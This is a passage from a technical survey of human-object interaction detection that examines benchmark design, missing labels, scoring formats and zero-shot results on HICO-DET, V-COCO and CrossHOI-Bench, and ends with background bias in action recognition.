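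Before processing any test image, the systems also receive a list of the possible answers, which names all 600 HICO-DET classes, including the unseen ones. Those 600 are only about 6% of the pairs that the dataset's verbs and objects could form. Kim and colleagues turn all the class names into text embeddings. Sarma and colleagues train a classifier with one output for each seen class, then expand it to 600 outputs for the test.

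Xuan and colleagues narrow the list further, to the interactions that suit the object. An airplane has nine, including boarding, inspecting and washing. If "washing an airplane" is an unseen class, the model still gets a list that includes washing and leaves out actions such as eating. Outside a benchmark, nobody would supply such a list for a truly new interaction.

An experiment by Cai and colleagues suggests how much the list helps. When their model scored only the interactions it had proposed for each person-object pair, it achieved 18.4% over all 600 classes. When it scored every interaction listed for the object, using the same pairs, the result rose to 29.9%. Any method that considers more answers would get some of this gain, because correct detections raise average precision even at low confidence, but the list also limits the extra answers to plausible ones.

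The labels also overlap. Bansal and colleagues show photographs of cyclists for which "hold bicycle", "sit on bicycle" and "straddle bicycle" are all correct, although the annotators chose only some of these labels. If researchers hold out "straddle bicycle", similar photographs can stay in the training set under "sit on bicycle". The model then learns what the posture looks like and only has to connect it with another word. An unseen verb with no near-synonym in training, such as "inspect", better tests whether the model can recognise a new interaction.

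### From GEN-VLKT to the systems of 2026

Scores on unseen classes have risen a lot since 2022. The table gives results for unseen classes only, most of them compiled by Cai and colleagues. LAIN comes from Kim and colleagues, DA-HOI (here with Grounding-DINO) from Xuan and colleagues, and HarnessHOI from Cai and colleagues. BC-HOI, from 2025, builds on BLIP-2, a larger vision-language model than CLIP.

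| System | Trained on HICO-DET | Rare-first | Non-rare-first | Unseen objects | Unseen verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no interaction training | no | 28.8 | 28.5 | 28.7 | 26.2 |
| GEN-VLKT (2022) | yes | 21.4 | 25.1 | 10.5 | 21.0 |
| CLIP4HOI (2023) | yes | 28.5 | 31.4 | 31.8 | 26.0 |
| LAIN, larger version (2025) | yes | 36.6 | 37.5 | 40.8 | 32.1 |
| BC-HOI (2025) | yes | 42.3 | 33.0 | 19.9 | 31.2 |
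| DA-HOI (2026) | yes | 43.3 | 41.5 | 50.2 | 36.9 |
| HarnessHOI (2026) | no | 40.2 | 33.6 | 35.5 | 33.9 |

The first row shows untrained CLIP, a reference point for the trained systems. Kim and colleagues noticed that earlier trained systems did worse than CLIP on rare-first combinations and unseen verbs. Training on hundreds of interactions had apparently made these systems lose some of CLIP's ability to handle others. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the tasks, since CLIP learned to match whole images with captions, while interaction detection requires details of particular people and objects. The newer trained systems score well above CLIP except for BC-HOI on unseen objects, where it scores less than half as much as on rare-first combinations.

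DA-HOI has an untrained version, which relies on phrase probabilities, and a trained version, which produced the results in the table. The trained version first pairs every detected person with every other detected person and object. An image with five people and six objects gives 5 × 10 = 50 pairs, most of which are not interacting. A small trained module therefore estimates whether each pair is interacting, using the appearance of the person and the object, the size and shape of their boxes, how much the boxes overlap and the direction from one to the other. It can also use the image outside the boxes, which helps when a box cuts off a hand. The system drops pairs that score below 0.15.

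For each remaining pair, the language model reads the list of candidate interactions with a special marker after each one. The system then compares the model's internal representation at each marker with its representation of the pair, using cosine similarity. This gives a score for every candidate in a single run. The final confidence is a product of four numbers. If "riding" scores 0.7, the pair scores 0.9 for interacting at all, and the detector is 0.95 sure of the person and 0.8 sure of the bicycle (all invented figures), the result is:

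0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.48

Xuan and colleagues use the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL as the language model and train only a small set of weights added to it. Replacing it with the 7-billion-parameter version raised the score on unseen verbs from 36.9% to 38.7% and on unseen objects from 48.7% to 50.8%, with DETR as the detector throughout.

Much of the remaining error comes from failing to find the right people and objects. When Xuan and colleagues gave DA-HOI the annotators' boxes instead of DETR's, its score on unseen rare-first combinations rose from 41.8% to 65.2%. This gain probably overstates the effect of inaccurate boxes, because HICO-DET's annotators drew boxes only around people and objects in a labelled pair, so using their boxes also removes many bystanders. BCOM, an earlier system, fell from 28.5% to 10.8% with the annotators' boxes. Xuan and colleagues say this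 is because it had learned to rely on the output of one particular detector.

HarnessHOI uses a single pretrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, for every step:

1. The model lists the people and objects in the image and gives a box for each.
2. It suggests what each person might be doing, and looks for anything the suggestion implies but the first pass missed. If someone seems to be holding a lead, for example, there may be a dog.
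3. It can ask for up to two enlarged crops of the image to check unclear regions.
4. If it now has several boxes for the same person or object, it picks the one that fits best.
5. For each pair that might be interacting, it answers a separate question about every interaction listed for that object.

The last step accounts for most of the improvement. When Cai and colleagues asked the same model to list all interactions and boxes in one answer, it scored 15.6% over all 600 classes. Using the boxes from the first step and then asking about each interaction gave 31.5%, and adding the search for missed objects and the crops raised this to 33.2%. The answer format can therefore affect the score more than closer inspection of the image does.

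Although Cai and colleagues call HarnessHOI training-free, they used HICO-DET's labels. They chose the prompts and settings by checking results on labelled training images, both on small samples and on the whole training set. This didn't change the model's weights and is a much weaker form of learning than training on the labels, but it gave the designers feedback on all 600 classes, including those the other systems had to treat as unseen.

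### Unseen classes can be easier than seen ones

Papers usually report scores on unseen and seen classes side by side. A small gap between them is a sign of good generalisation only if the two groups are equally difficult, and HarnessHOI's results show that they aren't.

Cai and colleagues ran HarnessHOI once on the test images and calculated an average precision for each of the 600 classes. They then sorted these same 600 figures into "unseen" and "seen" groups according to each of the four settings. Since the system had trained on none of the classes, the two labels mean nothing for it. Yet on the rare-first list, it scored 40.15% on the "unseen" classes and 31.46% on the "seen" ones. Weighting each group by its number of classes gives the overall score:

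(120 × 40.15 + 480 × 31.46) / 600 = 33.20

This system scores 8.7 points higher on the "unseen" classes than on the "seen" ones, and generalisation can't be the reason. The 120 rarest interactions are easier for it to detect than the rest. CLIP shows the same pattern, scoring 28.8% on the "unseen" classes and 22.0% on the "seen" ones.

One likely reason is that 80 of the 600 classes are called "no interaction", one for each object. They apply when a person and an object appear together but the person isn't doing anything with it. HarnessHOI scores only 9.55% on these, compared with 36.84% on the other 520. They average about 54 test examples each, while the rare classes average seven, so most of them probably fall in the "seen" group. If all 80 do, the score on the 400 real interactions in that group is:

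(480 × 31.46 − 80 × 9.55) / 400 = 35.8

The gap then shrinks from 8.7 points to 4.3, so on this assumption, about half of the apparent advantage of "unseen" interactions comes from classes that aren't interactions.

DA-HOI did train on the seen classes, separately for each setting. The next table compares its Grounding-DINO results with HarnessHOI's. A positive gap means a higher score on the unseen classes.

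| Setting | HarnessHOI unseen | HarnessHOI seen | Gap | DA-HOI unseen | DA-HOI seen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-first | 40.15 | 31.46 | +8.7 | 43.30 | 45.19 | −1.9 |
| Non-rare-first | 33.64 | 33.09 | +0.6 | 41.52 | 41.51 | 0.0 |
| Unseen objects | 35.45 | 32.75 | +2.7 | 50.15 | 44.31 | +5.8 |
| Unseen verbs | 33.87 | 33.09 | +0.8 | 36.88 | 45.66 | −8.8 |

On the rare-first list, DA-HOI scores 1.9 points lower on classes it never trained on than on those it did. If the unseen classes are easier, this gap understates how much it loses by not training on them. DA-HOI scores 13.7 points higher than HarnessHOI on the seen classes but only 3.2 points higher on the unseen ones, which suggests that most of the benefit of training was limited to the classes it trained on.

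That comparison is only a rough guide, because the two systems use different language models and detect objects differently. The difference in difficulty also varies from model to model, so there is no fixed correction to apply to other systems. On the non-rare-first list, HarnessHOI's two scores are almost equal, while untrained CLIP scores 6.5 points higher on the "unseen" classes. The obvious control would be the untrained version of DA-HOI, which scores 31.5% over all classes, but Xuan and colleagues don't report its unseen and seen scores separately.

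Comparing a system's scores on nearly the same classes, with and without their training examples, gives a better estimate. DA-HOI scores 47.5% on the 138 rare classes when it trains on all 600, and 43.3% on the 120 rarest when those are held out, a drop of 4.2 points. The two sets of classes differ slightly, and HarnessHOI, which is the same in both tests, scores 1.5 points lower on the smaller set. Holding out the examples therefore seems to lower DA-HOI's score by about three points. The older GEN-VLKT falls from 29.3% to 21.4% in the same comparison, so newer systems do seem to depend less on examples. However, these classes had fewer than ten examples each, so holding them out removed little training data.

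DA-HOI does better on objects that were missing from its interaction training. This is possible because the detector can find those objects, the list gives the actions people perform with them, and the verbs are mostly familiar from other objects. Bansal and colleagues built their system on this last point. They took training examples such as a person drinking from a glass and changed the word "glass" to "bottle", "mug" or "can", keeping the person's appearance and the position of the boxes the same. This works because people look much alike when they use similar things. However, similar things don't always allow the same actions. Bansal and colleagues note, for example, that a person can blow on a cake but not on a doughnut.

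The unseen-verb setting is the hardest for DA-HOI and comes closest to testing whether a model can recognise an unfamiliar action. HarnessHOI scores nearly the same on seen and unseen verbs, so a difference in difficulty is less likely to explain DA-HOI's 8.8-point shortfall on unseen ones. In 2022, GEN-VLKT scored 9.3 points lower on unseen verbs than on seen ones, at 21.0% and 30.2%. Both scores have risen by about 15 points since then, but the gap has hardly changed.

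### From HICO-DET to V-COCO

Another way to test generalisation is to train on one dataset and test on another. Xuan and colleagues trained DA-HOI on HICO-DET and tested it on V-COCO, where it scored 59.9%. The next best systems were BCOM at 48.9% and LAIN at 48.3%, while GEN-VLKT scored 42.3%.

The lead is much larger than the one DA-HOI has when both systems train on V-COCO itself:

| System | Trained on V-COCO | Trained on HICO-DET | Difference |
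|---|---|---|---|
| DA-HOI | 71.7 | 59.9 | −11.8 |
| BCOM | 69.9 | 48.9 | −21.0 |
| LAIN | 65.1 | 48.3 | −16.8 |

On the V-COCO test, DA-HOI leads BCOM by less than two points when both train on V-COCO, and by 11 points when both train on HICO-DET. Because the test is the same in both cases, the comparison doesn't depend on whether some groups of classes are harder than others. It is therefore better evidence that DA-HOI's training carries over to new material than the gaps between unseen and seen classes are.

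Compared with HICO-DET, though, V-COCO mostly adds new photographs and different labelling habits, not new actions. Both datasets include holding, riding, carrying, eating and cutting. V-COCO's photographs also come from COCO, so they show objects that standard detectors recognise well. HarnessHOI, without training on either dataset, scores 49.7% on V-COCO under the same scoring option, about the same as BCOM after training on HICO-DET. Cai and colleagues caution that papers define V-COCO's roles slightly differently, so a difference of a point or so between those two systems wouldn't mean much.

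## What does the score count as correct?

Every interaction score in the last section measures how well a model's answers match labels that annotators attached to the photographs. An answer that matches no label counts as a mistake, even if anyone looking at the picture would agree with it. The score also depends on how researchers convert a model's output into a form they can compare with the labels, and for multimodal language models the choice of method can double the score.

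### Right answers without a label

A photograph of someone on the steps of an airplane may not show whether the person is boarding or leaving. If the annotators chose "board", a model that answers "exit" loses points even though its answer fits the picture equally well. Lei and colleagues found similar cases throughout HICO-DET. In one image, a person could be catching or throwing a frisbee, but the annotators labeled only "catch". In another, someone may be inspecting a hair dryer, but the still image can't confirm it.

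Other photographs clearly show the action but lack the label. In one, a woman and a man sit on neighbouring couches, but only the woman has the label "sit on couch". In another, the annotators recorded that someone is cutting a cake but not that they are cutting with a knife.

To see how common these problems are, Lei and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen test images by hand:

| Problem | Images | Share |
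|---|---|---|
| A plausible interaction that the image can't confirm | 29 | 14.5% |
| A moment that fits two different actions | 12 | 6% |
| A person or object with no label | 58 | 29% |
| A labelled pair with some of its actions missing | 49 | 24.5% |

An image can have more than one of these problems, so the share with at least one is between 29% and 74%. Even 29% is high for a dataset where every unlabelled answer counts as wrong.

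Researchers have complained about missing labels in HICO-DET almost since its release. *Detecting and Recognizing Human-Object Interactions* (2017) noted that the dataset's annotators had not marked every object, and used a separate detector to compensate. *No-Frills Human-Object Interaction Detection* (2018), however, preferred HICO-DET to a rival dataset because HICO-DET's annotations were exhaustive for each interaction. A survey, *Human-Object Interaction Detection* (2020), then pointed out people and objects that were plainly interacting but had no label. It also warned against automatically marking unlabelled pairs as "no interaction", since the annotators had missed some real interactions. The hand check supports the critics, at least on whether every pair in an image has its labels.

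A hypothetical example shows how missing labels affect average precision. Suppose two test images each show two people sitting on couches, but the annotators labelled only one person in each. A detector finds all four people and all four couches, and correctly predicts "sit on couch" for each pair.

| Rank by confidence | Labelled? | Precision, existing labels | Recall, existing labels | Precision, complete labels |
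|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | no | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | yes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the existing labels, recall rises from 0 to 0.50 at rank 2 and to 1.00 at rank 4, and precision is 0.50 at both ranks. The average precision is therefore 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50. With complete labels it would be 1.00, because the detector made no mistakes.

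If the two labelled people had ranked first, the score would have been 1.00 even with the incomplete labels. An unlabelled pair lowers the score only when it ranks above a labelled one. This probably helps detectors trained on HICO-DET, which can learn which people the annotators tended to label, such as large figures in the foreground, and give everyone else lower confidence. A language model that has never trained on the dataset can't learn this tendency, so the missing labels may lower its scores more.

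The 80 "no interaction" classes are the worst affected. Most photographs contain many pairs of people and objects that have nothing to do with each other, and the annotators labelled only a few. In *Diagnosing Human-object Interaction Detectors*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2023) left these classes out of their analysis of eight detectors because the benchmark marks correct "no interaction" answers as false positives. The answers from HarnessHOI, the training-free system from the last section, include 2,196 of the 4,295 labelled "no interaction" pairs (51%), yet it averages only 9.55% on these classes. Missed pairs can't explain so low a score, so much of the loss must come from other answers that rank above the labelled ones, and some of those are probably right. In the easier Known Object setting, the same answers score 17.73%.

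V-COCO has a different difficulty, because the object of an action is sometimes out of view. Cai and colleagues count 3,969 such cases among the test set's 16,392 labels for objects and tools. The benchmark has two scoring rules. The strict rule requires the model to report that the object isn't visible, while the lenient rule ignores the model's prediction for that object. HarnessHOI scores 44.65% with the strict rule and 49.70% with the lenient one. For "lay", where people often hide most of the bed they are lying on, the same predictions score 18.74% and 43.50%.

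### One model, several scores

General-purpose language models do badly on HICO-DET when they answer in their own words. Lei and colleagues report scores of around 15%, compared with nearly 50% for the best specialised detectors, and attribute the gap to incomplete labels and exact matching. An experiment by Xuan and colleagues points to another cause. They kept the labels and the model the same and changed only how they obtained the model's answers.

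| How the model answers | mAP | Answers in an unusable format | Answers naming only one interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes its answer to a simple question | 14.23 | 36.8% | 80.9% |
| Picks from lettered options | 18.91 | 23.8% | 80.2% |
| Writes its answer after seeing worked examples | 19.57 | 18.8% | 78.8% |
| Writes nothing; researchers compute the probability of each candidate phrase | 31.50 | 0% | 0% |
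| Writes its answer, after training on HICO-DET | 31.61 | 6.3% | 58.2% |
| Probability of each candidate phrase, after training on HICO-DET | 39.87 | 0% | 0% |

The untrained model's score rises from 14.23% to 31.50% without any change to its weights. Training the model on HICO-DET while it still generates its answers as text brings almost exactly the same gain. Since the labels were equally incomplete in every row, missing labels can't be the main reason a model scores 15% instead of 30%.

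The model scores low partly because it usually names one interaction and stops. If it answers only "riding" for a cyclist, it misses the separate classes for holding, straddling and sitting on the bicycle. Answers the scoring program can't read and the lack of a confidence score also lower the score, but neither is the main cause. Worked examples halved the share of unusable answers but added only five points. When Xuan and colleagues used the probability of the model's written answer as its confidence, the scores in the first three rows rose by less than two points each.

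Scoring every candidate solves this, but it also benefits from a metric that barely penalises a system for submitting every option, as long as the doubtful ones rank at the bottom. Neither figure alone therefore measures how well the model recognises interactions, because the 31.50% measures how well it ranks a list that someone else supplied, and the 14.23% also depends on whether it follows instructions and mentions everything it could.

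The change of format also accounts for most of HarnessHOI's rise from 15.62% for direct answers to 33.20% for the full procedure. Cai and colleagues showed that more computing time doesn't explain the rise. Merging eight written answers per image took 50% longer than the full procedure but brought the score to only about 19.8%.

A bigger model doesn't make up for the format either. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scores 20.71% when it answers directly. Xuan and colleagues got their 31.50% from the 3-billion-parameter version, although they used a separate detector to draw the boxes.

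The wording of the questions can change the score even when the model detects nothing new. On V-COCO, Cai and colleagues compared two ways of scoring the same candidate pairs. One used a single question covering both the action and the object. The other used separate questions about whether the person was performing the action, whether its object was visible, and whether this was the object, then multiplied the results. Both produced the same number of correct detections for every action, but the separate questions raised the strict score from 41.10% to 44.65%, and for the object of "hit" from 30.73% to 57.19%, because the correct detections ranked higher. A lead of three or four points between two systems that extract their answers differently could come entirely from effects like this.

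### CrossHOI-Bench

Lei and colleagues built CrossHOI-Bench, a benchmark that avoids exact matching. They argue that labelling everything wouldn't be enough, because more labelling can't settle whether a person on the steps is boarding or leaving. The benchmark gives the model an image and four options, one or more of which may be correct. An option counts as wrong only if someone has judged it wrong for that image.

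The correct options come mostly from HICO-DET's labels, with clear but unlabelled interactions added by hand. The wrong ones went through several steps:

1. For each person-object pair, the team listed the actions that suit the object and removed those with a label.
2. GPT-4.1 sorted the rest into actions that fit the image and actions that don't, and the team kept only the second group.
3. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and GPT-4o checked each remaining action, which stayed only if both models judged it wrong.
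4. Four human annotators reviewed every question and decided by majority vote. They restored difficult cases that the models had filtered out, and added wrong options that a careless observer might choose, such as something a neighbour is doing or "hold" where the person is hugging.

The human annotators changed 1,956 of the 5,096 options, including 54% of the wrong ones, and all four agreed 91% of the time.

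They also removed easy scenes, such as a group of people all riding bicycles. The new test set has 1,274 images. Images with one person and one object make up 33.1% of it, down from 60.2% in HICO-DET's test set. Images in which several people do different things make up 31.2%, up from 7.5%.

The selection also changed how common each interaction is. HICO-DET's training and test sets have almost the same mix of classes, so a model can benefit from learning which interactions are frequent. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far apart two such mixes are. If *p* is a class's share in one set and *q* its share in the other, the divergence is the sum over all classes of

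p × ln(p / q)

The KL divergence between two class mixes is zero when they are identical. Lei and colleagues report 0.088 between HICO-DET's training and test sets, and 0.629 between the training set and their own test set. For comparison, in a dataset with two classes, the divergence between a 50–50 split and a 70–30 split is 0.087, and between a 50–50 split and a 92–8 split it is 0.61. Any small sample spread over 600 classes would show some of the increase, but probably not most of it.

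Two smaller sets accompany the main one. The first has 647 questions about V-COCO images in which people close together do different things. The second has 1,852 questions about interactions from SWiG-HOI between two people, such as encouraging someone.

The benchmark has three settings. In Setting 1, the model must first locate the person with an IoU of at least 0.5, then choose among the options. In Setting 2, the model receives the person's bounding box. In Setting 3, the question covers everyone in the image, so the model doesn't have to work out who is doing what.

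Suppose a surfer is jumping and also holding the board, and the model ticks only "jump". Its precision is 1, since everything it ticked is right, and its recall is 0.5. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

Instance-F1 averages this figure over questions, Macro-F1 calculates it for each class and averages over classes, and Micro-F1 pools all the options before calculating it. Exact match is stricter and gives this answer zero, because the model must select every correct option and no wrong ones.

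The F1 scores are more lenient than they look. Of the 5,096 options, 2,330 are correct, so a program that ticked all four boxes on every question would have a precision of 46%, a recall of 100% and a Micro-F1 of about 63%. No model in Setting 1 reaches that score, though models in that setting also have to find the person. Ticking every box can't inflate the exact match score in the same way.

### Language models against specialised detectors

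In the table, ADA-CM and CMD-SE are specialised detectors that use CLIP. The other four are multimodal language models that were not trained on the task. All figures are Instance-F1 except those in the third column.

| Model | Setting 1 | Setting 1, exact match | Setting 1, boxes from DETR | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADA-CM | 47.8 | 19.2 | – | 56.3 | 56.2 |
| CMD-SE | 44.7 | 20.3 | – | – | 57.3 |
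| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.9 | 26.1 | 67.3 | 69.5 | 67.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 38.7 | 20.3 | 66.1 | 67.4 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5 | 14.3 | 56.9 | 57.3 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 66.7 |

In Setting 1, Qwen2.5-VL-32B beats the best specialised detector by 5.2 points on Instance-F1. Lei and colleagues resampled the questions and estimated margins of error of about two points either way for both models, so the lead is unlikely to be chance. Qwen2.5-VL-32B also leads on exact match and on Macro-F1, where it scores 50.7% to CMD-SE's 47.5%. ADA-CM is negligibly ahead on Micro-F1, with 61.7% to Qwen2.5-VL-32B's 61.4%.

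Qwen3-VL-30B scored only 0.3% in Setting 1 because it produced hardly any usable boxes, and a question counts only if the model has found the person. Its precision was 100% on the few questions that did count, though judging by its Micro-F1 of 0.5%, it got only about six options right in the whole test. The same model scored 63.6% when DETR supplied the boxes, so it can recognise at least some interactions. The coordinate system may explain the unusable boxes. The prompt asked for positions in pixels, whereas Cai and colleagues have a later Qwen model give positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000. If Qwen3-VL-30B used that scale here, nearly every box would be in the wrong place.

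This case also shows a problem with Macro-F1, which is 29.1% for Qwen3-VL-30B. Six correct options can cover at most six of the 600 classes, so the figure can't be an average over all 600. It presumably leaves out classes for which the model gave no answer, which favours models that answer rarely.

Finding people and objects is the main obstacle for the other language models too. InternVL3-38B gains 27 points when DETR draws the boxes. In an additional test, the model had to find the object as well as the person, which is closer to what HICO-DET requires. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 11.5%, behind ADA-CM's 42.1%, but moved slightly ahead again with DETR's boxes, at 45.6%. So the claim that large language models now match specialised detectors holds for naming the interaction, but for the complete task only if another program does the detecting.

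### Missed actions and borrowed ones

Lei and colleagues examined 200 questions that ADA-CM answered correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-32B did not, excluding failures to find the person. In 54% of them, Qwen missed one of several simultaneous actions. For example, it detected that someone was riding a horse but not that they were also hugging it. In another 16%, it attributed a neighbour's action to the person. It confused similar interactions in 13%, and in 8% its answer had no visible basis.

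They conclude that specialised detectors are better at recognising several actions at once, because their training data often gives one pair several labels. The sample was bound to favour that conclusion, since it contained only questions the specialised detector had answered correctly. The overall figures don't show the same advantage. In Setting 1, Qwen2.5-VL-32B has an average precision per question of 75.0% and a recall of 52.0%, and ADA-CM has 76.3% and 51.8%. When both receive the person's box, the language model's recall is higher, at 66.6% compared with 62.2%. Smaller language models do miss many correct answers, with recall often about 30 points below precision.

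The benchmark's treatment of ambiguous images may also add to the misses. Where a person could be boarding or leaving a boat, the annotators marked both options as correct, and a model must select both for full credit. A model that selects only "board" gets an F1 of 0.67 and no credit for an exact match, as if it had overlooked an action. But nobody boards and leaves a boat at the same moment, so choosing one reading is sensible. Accepting either answer would fit the benchmark's aim better than requiring both.

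The evidence on neighbours' actions is stronger. Across five language models, 20–25% of wrong answers assigned the target person a nearby person's action. In one image of a ball game, Qwen2.5-VL-32B labelled a defender as throwing the ball when the defender was blocking it. Settings 2 and 3 use the same images, so comparing them provides a second check. When the question changes from "what is happening here?" to "what is this person doing?", average precision falls by 9.1 points for InternVL3-8B, 5.2 for InternVL3-38B, and 2.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. These models can often detect that someone in the picture is throwing a ball without identifying who it is.

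Specialised detectors make the same mistake a little less often. On 200 images in which neighbours were doing different things, Qwen2.5-VL-32B confused them 44 times and CMMP, a specialised detector, 30 times. With so few images, much of the difference could be due to chance. Lei and colleagues suggest that cropping the region around each person helps specialised detectors, but that the crops still contain other people's arms and legs when a group stands close together.

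The models made a related error in a variant of Setting 2, where the question specified the object as well as the person. If someone was sitting on a bench with a book and the question was about the bench, the models often ticked "hold a book" too. Such answers made up 9.5% of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's errors and 11.6% of InternVL3-38B's.

Training on the task changes the pattern of errors. Lei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions built from HICO-DET's training images, and it began to select more options, so its recall overtook its precision. Its recall had been about the same on common and rare interactions before training, but was much higher on common ones afterwards.

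### Is the comparison fair?

Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the models that screened the wrong options, also ranked first. If its screening removed options that it would have confused with the correct answer, the test could be easier for it than for the other models.

Lei and colleagues reply that the specialised detectors agree with the screening even more than the language models do. Four of the five detectors reject about 99% of the screened options and CMD-SE rejects 97%, while the language models reject between 96% and 98%. But the researchers count an option as rejected whenever a detector's confidence in it is below 0.2, and these detectors often give low confidence to correct answers too. When the researchers accepted ADA-CM's answers only at a confidence of 0.3 or higher, its Instance-F1 fell from 47.8% to 33.8%. A detector can therefore reach a 99% rejection rate easily, so the rate is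 not very informative. More reassuringly, Qwen2.5-VL-32B has the lowest agreement of the ten models, at 95.7%. It accepts about 4% of the options it had judged wrong during the screening, so it does not perfectly reproduce its earlier judgments.

Their second reply is more direct. They rebuilt a random 12% of the benchmark without using Qwen2.5-VL-32B in the screening, and the model scored 57.5% on that version and 56.3% on the original. The sample of about 150 questions is too small to rule out an effect of several points, but the scores show no sign that the screening helped the model. The human annotators had also replaced more than half of the wrong options by then.

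A second objection is that the two kinds of model answer differently. The language models are given the four options and choose among them. A specialised detector ranks all the interactions it can detect, without being given the options, and the researchers check whether any of its five most confident predictions appear among them. If the correct answer ranks sixth, the detector gets no credit, even if the other three options rank lower. The procedure also helps the detectors, because wrong predictions that aren't among the options don't lower their scores.

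Lei and colleagues defend using five predictions by showing that the alternatives are no better overall. With three, ADA-CM's Instance-F1 drops to 40.9%. With ten, it rises to 50.6%, but exact match falls from 19.1% to 15.5%, and every confidence threshold they tried did worse. Even 50.6% is below Qwen2.5-VL-32B's 52.9%, though that gap is small enough to be chance. None of these variants lets the detector choose from only the four options, as the language models do. The obvious test would be to rank those options by the detector's own confidence. Until someone runs it, the five-point lead in Setting 1 is weak evidence that one type of model understands interactions better than the other.

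Lei and colleagues accept that multiple choice is also easier than describing a scene unaided. They present the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and say a high score doesn't show that a model could name the interaction without the options. A low score is more informative, because a model that can't pick the right answer from four is unlikely to produce it on its own.

Results on the two smaller sets show how much the scores depend on familiar labels. CMMP, trained on HICO-DET, falls from 46.6% on the main set to 28.4% on the crowded V-COCO scenes. CMD-SE falls from 44.7% to 7.4% on the SWiG-HOI questions, where its precision is 100% but none of its answers is completely correct. This suggests its top five predictions hardly ever included any of the options, since most SWiG-HOI interactions aren't in the HICO-DET data it was trained on. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scores about 53% on all three sets.

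With the person's box supplied, Qwen3-VL-30B scores 74.9% on interactions between two people and 56.0% on the crowded scenes, even though "encourage" is subtler to see than "hold". The gap is wider on exact match, at 45.6% and 8.4%. SWiG-HOI has only one annotated person per image, so its questions don't include the neighbours' actions that make the crowded scenes hard. Lei and colleagues also note that people often recognise interactions between two people from their context, and a model may be able to do the same without examining how the two behave towards each other.

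## Can a model name the action from the scene and the objects?

Most videos shot on a golf course show people playing golf, so a model that recognises golf courses can correctly label many clips "golf swing" without using any information about what the person is doing. Ordinary training rewards any cue that predicts the label, including the background. The grass also fills much more of the frame than the golfer does. Aglinskas and Anzellotti (2025), in *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks*, suggest that this is why networks learn background features faster than bodies.

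Computer-generated clips show the scene's effect directly because the movement can stay the same while the scene changes. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) placed each action in an autumn park, a grey plaza and a bright stadium. In the park, models tended to give a few answers, including golf, regardless of the movement.

### Separating the person from the setting

Static bias can come from the background or from objects. Researchers have several tests for it, but each can miss it in a different way.

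| Change to the clip | What the model can still use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the person | Scene and nearby objects | The cover shows where the person is and how they move around |
| Cover the background | Body, clothing, sometimes a held object | The model may never have met a figure on a blank field |
| Put the person on another clip's background | The person and a misleading scene | Cut-out edges, and mismatched lighting and scale |
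| Keep a single frame | Posture, scene and objects | Posture is part of many actions, so success needn't mean a shortcut |
| Use a mimed action | Body movement without the usual props | People may move differently without the real object |

In *Human Action Recognition without Human*, He, Shirakabe and colleagues (2016) removed the people from UCF101 clips and tried to classify the clips from the background alone. In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019) covered people with boxes as part of a training method meant to make a model's features independent of the scene. StillMix (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) blends still frames into training clips without changing the labels, so that static appearance becomes a less reliable cue.

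*Mimetics* (Weinzaepfel and Rogez, 2019) collects just over 700 clips of people miming actions from 50 Kinetics classes. In one, footballers on a pitch pretend to bowl with a football, and a leading model of the time classified the clip as "shooting goal". The paper also reports that a video network trained on Kinetics-400 with a grey box over every person scored 65.7% on normal clips, compared with 74.5% for the same network trained on the original videos.

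That result shows how much of Kinetics a model could classify with no people visible, but not what a normally trained model relies on. When Weinzaepfel and Rogez covered the people only at test time, the normally trained network's accuracy fell to 38.7%. When they covered everything outside the boxes around people, it fell to 45.7%, so the network was using both the people and their surroundings. A third network, trained only on the contents of those boxes, scored 65.8% on normal clips, almost exactly the same as the network trained with no people visible. The two sources of information overlap a great deal, partly because a box around a person also contains some of the scene, such as the snow around a skier.

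### Swapping the backgrounds

In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) tested several kinds of model on HAT Action Swap, a set of edited Kinetics clips that Chung and colleagues released in 2022. Each clip places a person cut from one video onto the background of another, from which software has erased the original person. Examples in the 2025 paper include someone reading a book on a baseball field and someone opening a bottle in front of a window-cleaning scene.

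The evaluation measured how often a model named the person's action and how often it named the action that belonged to the background. In the table, each model chose from five options: those two actions and three random ones. Slow-Only is a conventional video classifier, SigLIP2 is a contrastive model similar to CLIP, and InternVL3 is a multimodal language model. The last column gives accuracy on the mimed clips from Mimetics.

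| Model | Person's action | Background's action | Mimed clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 35.8% | 55.4% | 57.6% |
| CLIP | 29.3% | 53.7% | 46.8% |
| SigLIP2 | 25.5% | 58.9% | 49.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.3% | 48.8% | 62.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | 45.7% | 48.4% | 66.6% |

Every model chose the background's action more often than the person's, though the largest model chose the two almost equally often. Making InternVL3 about ten times larger raised the first column by 5.4 points but lowered the second by less than half a point. Giving it more frames improved both. CLIP and SigLIP2 received only the middle frame of each clip, so some of InternVL3's advantage may come from seeing more frames.

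How much the background influenced CLIP depended on how distinctive it was. When choosing among all 400 Kinetics labels, CLIP picked "presenting weather forecast" for 89% of the clips with a weather-forecast background, whatever the person was doing. It never picked "playing clarinet" for clips with backgrounds from that action, which people do in all sorts of places, but it still picked the person's actual action for only 11% of those clips.

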